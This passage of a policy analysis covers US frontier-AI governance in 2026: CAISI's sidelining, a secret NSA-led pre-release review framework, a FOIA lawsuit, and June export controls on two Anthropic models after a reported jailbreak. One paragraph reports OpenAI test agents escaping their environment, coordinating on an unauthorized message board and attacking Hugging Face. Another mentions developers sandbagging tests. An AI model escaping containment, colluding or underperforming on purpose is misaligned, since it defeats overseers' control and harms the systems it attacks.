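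Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The department gave no explanation, and the deletion does not show that the agreements had ended.

In June the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leading figures, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director,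 Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

CAISI's next name change reflected Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". On 29 September he signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and NASA began revising its communications to comply, according to a notice on Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November ABC News reported that it still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

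### Protection and control

Security status probably helped the American body survive in 2025, but it did not protect the body's independence in 2026. Much of the body's weakness predated that status. No law set out its duties or protected its director, and it depended on the goodwill of the companies it tested and the department that housed it. A White House could have removed the head of an institute for AI fairness just as easily. Burns's removal had more to do with a quarrel over one company than with secrecy or weapons.

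The security frame raised the stakes. When advanced models began to look dangerous to banks and infrastructure, cabinet members wanted to make the decisions themselves rather than leave them to a small testing office. Axios reports that Bessent's concern about the financial sector led Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take an interest, and that Bessent was also arguing with the national cyber director over who should lead the response. CAISI's staff had the expertise but not the authority that Hansen and Nissenbaum expected specialists to gain, and politicians could ignore their advice.

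According to ABC News, some people welcome closer ties to the White House because they think proximity to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Both are possible, since an official who relies on the center's advice has more reason to fund it and to control what it publishes.

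The British experience suggests that a testing body can have a security mandate and keep its influence. The AI Security Institute also lacks regulatory powers and has close links to the intelligence services. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This evidence is imperfect because developers choose what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

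In July 2026 the British prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office under the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. This also brought it closer to political leaders, but by then it had a large budget and an established research staff. British ministers also have less at stake in the companies it tests, most of which are American.

The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill in June that would write the American body into law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Transformer argues that this would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit. A statute could also require the center to publish its results or give its director a fixed term. Without provisions like these, the law would do less to protect the center's independence than to prevent its abolition.

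## The secret US rules for testing frontier models, 2026

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role in judging frontier models to other agencies. The order relies mainly on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. It required secrecy only for the benchmark that measures what a model can do in a cyberattack. By November the White House was also withholding the procedure, the names of the organizations with early access, and any explanation of the legal basis.

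### How Mythos changed the policy

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, because it could find security flaws in software. Under Project Glasswing, the company let a limited group of companies and organizations use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the model's abilities "galvanized the national security community".

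This warning was easier to check than the one Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, which combined a forecast with a study he would describe only in outline. If a model finds a flaw in a program, another specialist can test whether the attack works. Hersman adds that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, so the path from a capability to its misuse is clear, whereas examples of biological misuse are rare. Anthropic had also delayed selling a product, which made its warning more credible than signing a statement would have, though the delay was also good publicity.

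The White House had just changed personnel when it received the warning. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* attributes the new policy to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also notes that David Sacks, the AI adviser who had championed deregulation, left in late March. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, who took over much of his role, were more concerned about security. In late April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with industry about Mythos and similar models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

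CyberScoop reported that an early draft of the order would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models for cybersecurity and national security concerns. Trump postponed the signing in May, hours before the White House was due to announce it. The version he signed in June allowed 30 days. In securitization terms, he was the enabling audience, and he accepted his officials' claim about the danger but only part of their remedy.

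### What the order provides

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
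2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The NSA director makes the "determination" in the first step after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Grammatically, "determination" seems to refer to setting the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists takes it to include deciding which models cross the threshold. On that reading, the director would both set the threshold and apply it.

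The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before everyone else, so a developer that went through every step could wait much longer than a month to sell its product widely.

Section 3(c) of Trump's order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite the section as authority for such a system, but they can still use powers they already have. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for keeping its model for 40 days.

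Biden's order required developers to report and made the threshold public. Under Trump's order, developers can decline to take part, but they have to ask the government what the threshold is. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

### A weapons frame or a cyber frame?

The order does not mention CBRN weapons, though its drafters almost certainly knew about the risk. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the tests CAISI announced in May would cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity, and some of the concern about Mythos was that it might help people make biological weapons.

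This arguably extends the weapons frame. The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction left room for future weapons, and Biden's order had put automated hacking in the same legal category as CBRN weapons. The new system also resembles what governments and companies had built for CBRN risks, with tests before release, a threshold for dangerous ability, and test questions that only a security agency is supposed to see.

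What the order protects and the remedies it offers suggest something different. Trump directed agencies to defend government networks and to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get better cybersecurity tools. Criminals already attack all of these, and the order does not claim that such attacks would cause mass casualties. The system of trusted partners also makes sense only for cyber risks. A bank with early access to a model like Mythos can find and fix flaws in its software before an attacker has the same model, but a hospital with early access to a model that could design pathogens could not make its patients immune in the same way.

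A frame that security officials had used for cyberspace long before language models seems to have replaced the weapons frame, but with procedures that the weapons frame had made familiar. The order's wording is also closer to risk than to threat, since it refers to "new national security considerations" and to hardening systems, not to the nation's survival.

The order requires no new biological benchmark, so work on biological benchmarks stayed with CAISI, which was losing influence. Hersman expects that cyber threats "won't take center stage for long" and warns that measures designed for them will not suit biological threats, about which government and industry have no established channel for sharing information.

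### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

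The White House gave no public reason. It may have worried that attackers could learn from the reports, or the cause may have been rivalry between agencies. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross. An agency that stops publishing becomes less visible to Congress and the press, and so easier to sideline.

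If the pause was meant to last only while agencies implemented the order, it should have ended in August, when they finished the framework. Yet ABC News reported in November that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research. Scale AI released results from the chemistry test it had developed with the center, but that was a private company's decision about its own product.

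Cairncross meanwhile gained more say over the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to move to the White House and report to him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center, according to the report. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

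That is a reasonable aim for an agency whose advice had little influence in June. But two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under such an arrangement, if the center buried an unwelcome finding about a model, Congress could not easily tell whether the Commerce Department or the White House had made the decision.

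Intelligence officials gained influence as well. At the start of October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Reuters describes Clayton's task as coordinating government efforts to keep the American lead in AI.

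### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said two days later that they had met the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

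Trump had ordered a classified benchmark but not a classified framework, and outside observers had expected to read the framework. The official told Axios that the White House would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with industry. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies were among those present. Companies that were not invited learned nothing about it. Allied governments may not have either, since Axios could not establish in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

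Some details have come out anyway. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would apply only to the most advanced American products. If both are right, the framework excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous after its release. The White House may have had a good reason for leaving them out, such as the difficulty of giving anyone a head start on a model that everyone can download, but outsiders cannot tell what its reason was without the text of the rules.

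It is also unclear how much the framework added. Before it existed, the government had already worked with OpenAI ahead of the 9 July launch of GPT-5.6, and Google had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance. In June OpenAI also limited some new models to vetted partners at the government's request.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also requested records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same order. After three weeks without receiving any records, it sued four agencies, including Cairncross's office.

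Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangements "a secret de facto regulatory regime". They were officially voluntary, but the complaint points out that the government had recently given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order that took two of its models offline worldwide. Companies deciding whether to volunteer would presumably have taken that order into account.

The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) lists people who had to make decisions without seeing the rules. California's legislature was voting on its own AI standards. Congress had to decide whether to renew the legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. An official had said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" if those protections lapsed, but Congress did not know how the project worked.

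In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything, leaving little more than the names of Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, as participants in the discussions. Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

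On 30 October the government refused to release any of these, despite the agreement it had reached with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported a few days later. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the government's letter and its index of the records:

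| Withheld record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cyber threat information, and privileges for internal and presidential communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Privileges for internal, presidential and legal communications |
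| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 pages | National security, the same law, and commercial confidentiality |

The messages about partners in the index begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early access before they had finished the rules for it. The government said it drew up the lists of partners from confidential customer lists supplied for national security purposes. This suggests that existing customers of a leading AI company had the best chance of becoming partners, which matters to smaller developers.

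The government identified only one record on legal authority, the draft from May. It was written before the order, so the public cannot learn from it what authority officials now claim for programmes already running.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. In August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified, and the White House had shared it with a group of companies. Officials may have classified it later, or they may have meant that parts of it refer to the classified benchmark. In the second case, the government could withhold only those parts, because the law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from classified material. The government said it could not separate any releasable material in the 60 pages.

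Its claim about internal deliberations also looks weak, since courts have generally refused to let agencies use that privilege to withhold a policy they have adopted. But the separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, and a judge might accept it. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the exemptions by 6 November. As of early December, there was no public sign of a ruling, the framework's release, or new reports from CAISSI.

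The order itself needed no extraordinary measure. Presidents routinely classify information, and no law requires CAISI to publish its evaluations. Calling the framework voluntary also avoided the public notice and comment that agencies must normally provide before imposing a binding rule. The refusal under the Freedom of Information Act is closer to the special right that Wæver described, since national security is now one of the grounds for withholding a procedure that would otherwise be much harder to keep secret.

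### The case for security handling

Semafor's column on the framework defends some of the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and that the real use of the reviews is to let the government learn in advance what a model can do. That knowledge would help with both cyber defence and cyberattack, and a government would want to keep it private in any case.

The NSA is also a sensible choice for the work because it has expertise and classified information about foreign hackers that CAISI lacks, much as the NNSA has nuclear knowledge that Anthropic lacks. Developers would be foolish to hand over unreleased models without protection for their trade secrets, and the order promises that protection in some detail.

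If the head start is the main purpose, though, the public should not treat the reviews as safety tests. The NSA gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws that software makers do not know about, so it sometimes has a reason to leave a flaw unfixed. It can still test models well, but outsiders have more reason to ask who checks its decisions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests had weakened trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

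The argument for a head start also applies to test findings, not to the testing procedure. Semafor's own column notes that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. Knowing that the government may have a model for 30 days, which is already public in the order, would not help a foreign spy attack a bank.

### What had to be secret

The different kinds of information in the system need different degrees of secrecy.

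| Information | Best reason to withhold it | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers could train models on them, and they may expose NSA methods | The general skills tested |
| Flaws that nobody has fixed | Attackers could use them | The details, once a fix is widely installed |
| The threshold | Developers could aim just below it | How often it changes and how many models have crossed it |
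| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would know where to find an unreleased model | The criteria, and the number and type of partners |
| Procedure, decision-makers and legal authority | None that is apparent | All of it, including any way to appeal |

The threshold is the hardest case. A developer who knew it might deliberately make a model perform badly on the tests, or stop improving the model just short of it. But stopping short might be exactly what the government wants, and Biden's public threshold gave companies the same opportunity. The reason for secrecy is stronger if the threshold describes a particular kind of attack that worries the NSA.

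Protect Democracy draws a similar line. It asks only for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. But it counts the partners' names as part of that architecture, and those are harder to justify releasing in full. A list of organizations with early access to a model like Mythos would interest any intelligence service, as well as the partners' competitors, who may be using software with flaws that the partners have already fixed. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would let competitors apply without giving intelligence services a list.

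An incident in July shows how much detail about a serious security failure can safely become public. AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

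Protect Democracy contrasts those reports with the government's silence. Outside researchers now know a good deal about how OpenAI's safeguards failed, but not whether the government's reviews would check for the same behaviour. A yes or no from the government would be enough for some purposes, and it is hard to see how that would help an attacker. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was describing a past incident, while the government has to protect tests it will use again. Still, the companies disclosed far more about an actual attack than the White House has about the steps in a review.

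Secrecy also makes the framework harder to correct. The material that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court includes a warning that a process built on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance without input from researchers or the public. Officials wrote the rules in 60 days, before anyone had much experience with such reviews, so the first version probably contains mistakes. For now, only the government and the companies it invites can look for them.

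### Budd's letter and the proposal for outside assessors

The first public request from Congress for more openness came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supported the new arrangements. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, a little over two weeks after the first report of CAISI's silence. In the letter, published in full in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency. He wanted CAISI's research published "to the extent possible", which leaves room to withhold dangerous details.

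Budd argued for openness in security terms. CAISI had published research on serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and he argued that businesses needed such findings to avoid unsafe Chinese products. This was probably the argument most likely to persuade his readers. It is a weaker argument for publishing reports on American models, since those could embarrass American companies and help foreign competitors. ABC News reports that in August others in Congress began asking about the missing reports.

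The Federation of American Scientists proposed a more detailed remedy in October. Its first recommendation is that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. They could check the NSA's standards without making the benchmark public, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

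The federation argues that such assessors would have no stake in the outcome because they take no money from AI developers. But they do take money from the government, and several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch a technical mistake, but less likely to challenge the agency over whether it should be running the tests. Adding another step would also take time, which matters when developers release new models every few weeks or months. The federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Pentagon.

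The second recommendation is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what a partner does, so a power grid operator, for example, could see whether it qualified and ask why if the government turned it down. Publishing them would be cheap, reveal nothing about the tests, and require no new law. It would also make favouritism easier to spot, provided the government published enough about its choices to compare them with the criteria.

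## The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic's models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised voluntary testing. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. This came closer than any earlier American measure on frontier AI to the emergency action Wæver described, because a few officials decided within about a day that a danger could not wait for the normal process.

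### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which went on general release on 9 June, has filters that block most work resembling a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy first mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'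 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

According to an Anthropic source, officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Axios that officials had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. The models were offline by about 10 p.m. By either account, Anthropic had less than a working day's notice.

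Lutnick required a licence for sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but they also lost access.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right to change the terms again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

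### Export control for weapons and dual-use goods

The State Department licenses exports of weapons such as missiles and tanks, along with the technical data for making them. The Commerce Department covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools and advanced chips. Whether a dual-use export needs a licence normally depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. Commerce publishes a list of controlled items, so exporters can look most of this up. The government has treated software as a weapon before, classing strong encryption as a munition until 1996.

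Because no list can include every item that might be misused, Commerce can tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that a particular export needs a licence. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) links the power to weapons of mass destruction, since Commerce can use it when an export might contribute to developing them. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

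Sharing technology within the United States can also count as an export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer from abroad, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. The rule exists because people can carry knowledge home. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that at Anthropic, the rule threatened to shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

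Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows "is informed" letters when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

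### Is using a model over the internet an export?

A missile leaves the country when someone ships it. A Fable user in Paris sends a question and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But a control on weights would affect only some of Anthropic's employees, not its customers.
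- **Dangerous outputs.** The rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which could arguably cover a working cyberattack. It would not cover most of what people ask Fable for.
- **Any access at all.** This is the broadest reading and the least certain in law, and it is what Lutnick restricted.

The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

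The government could reply that access can amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of "distillation", in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. This comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States, but for users abroad, the department's own opinions are the bigger obstacle to the government's argument.

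The second power also fits the order badly. It concerns military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for everyone from British hospitals to Canadian law firms. An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

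### The threat and its audience

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he named a risk from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Both can be right if he repeated the danger described in the regulation without adding any facts. Outside the letter, officials talked about the jailbreak. David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, said it made a "cyber weapon" operable.

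The referent object was national security. More specifically, one official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The public argument was almost entirely about hacking, although the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Mythos 5 also lacked strict biological safeguards.

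Anthropic had made half of the securitizing move itself by saying repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for the general public. Officials therefore only needed to be convinced that Fable's safeguards had failed, and Jassy's report convinced them. The enabling audience was very small because the order needed only Lutnick's signature. Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the calls, but Congress had no part in the decision.

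### The steps officials skipped

| Ordinary step | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | None. The agencies had not yet built the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 |
| Consultation | No formal review by other departments and no public comment |
| Notice and reasons | A telephone deadline, then a letter without supporting facts |
| A chance to answer the evidence | Calls on the day, during which Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
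| Appeal | No public procedure for contesting the finding, though Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence |

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that there had been no formal review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their approval. Much of the rest was probably lawful too, because Congress has exempted export decisions from the usual rules on public comment and from most court review.

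Lutnick's first power is more doubtful. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether he had held the consultation and given the public notice that the same section of the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked how the department distinguished Anthropic's models from others with similar abilities. An export expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Lutnick had a statute to cite, but he stretched it to cover ordinary use of a commercial product, so the order is an extraordinary measure by the procedural test.

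### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. But its account of 30 June added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

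Anthropic then tried the task on eight other models. All of them produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable for this task.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the Amazon report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 100 security specialists urged the government to lift the order, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so its view is public only through Anthropic.

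The comparison with weaker models shows that the demonstration was unremarkable, but it does not rule out the same technique unlocking something worse. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. It says that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak in Fable, and that Amazon's technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government could have answered this with one serious example, described in general terms, but has not done so publicly.

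Unnamed sources also told Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that nobody explained the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

### The case for speed

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the best argument for the government, which is that it should stop the possible export first and judge the technical merits afterwards. A public consultation on a jailbreak would advertise it. A suspension can also be reversed, whereas nobody can take back an attack tool once a foreign intelligence service has it. Officials told Politico that they acted only after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the order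 would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

This argument reasonably supports a short pause on thin evidence, but it is a weaker defence of what officials did. They gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Training a better filter and agreeing its terms took more than two weeks, so withdrawal was the only option. Officials could also have objected earlier. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its launch and approved its release.

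The pause also had security drawbacks, since defenders lost access to the models while attackers kept working. The new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also interrupts harmless coding more often.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

Critics suspected that the export order was motivated by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering agencies to stop using its products. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record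 justifying those actions as "slim". When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

A less personal explanation received little attention. Herrera and Nolan summarize a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The company widely named in the press denied any such links, and a source close to Anthropic said the lab had cut off access promptly when asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls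 before Fable's launch.

This dispute fits Lutnick's legal grounds better than the jailbreak does. A growing partner list naturally raises concern about "diversion" to foreign military intelligence. The dispute would also explain why he included Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak to get around Fable's filters, and why the first organizations to regain access were American. But officials did not make this case in public, and it would have justified removing particular partners rather than cutting off every foreigner.

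The record therefore supports the claims that the bypass was real and that the worry about who had Mythos was plausible, but not the claim that Fable had given attackers a dangerous new ability. It also doesn't prove that the order against Anthropic was retaliation. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so its concern went beyond one company, although this was a request rather than an order. The earlier quarrel may well have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic's explanation. They could have addressed much of the suspicion of retaliation by publishing a standard and applying it to every developer.

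### Voluntary testing after the order

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic made new commitments to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls.

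The order also worked against the administration's other aims. Trump had set up a programme in 2025 to sell complete American AI systems to allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted, and those allies had now seen a leading American model become unavailable overnight. French politicians called for technology that a foreign government could not switch off. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democrats warned that "ad hoc and unpredictable" restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They said that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, but gave no evidence that the suspension was the cause.

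Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States had begun licensing frontier AI without admitting it. Officials came close to confirming this. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't come forward.

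## Weapons language in Congress's AI bills

By the summer of 2026, officials were using powers that Congress had written for other purposes to decide who could use the most advanced models. Members of Congress had been drafting rules specifically for AI since April 2024, and most of their proposals start from a list of weapons. The list has grown, and the drafters disagree about which department should apply it. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

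### The first proposals, 2024

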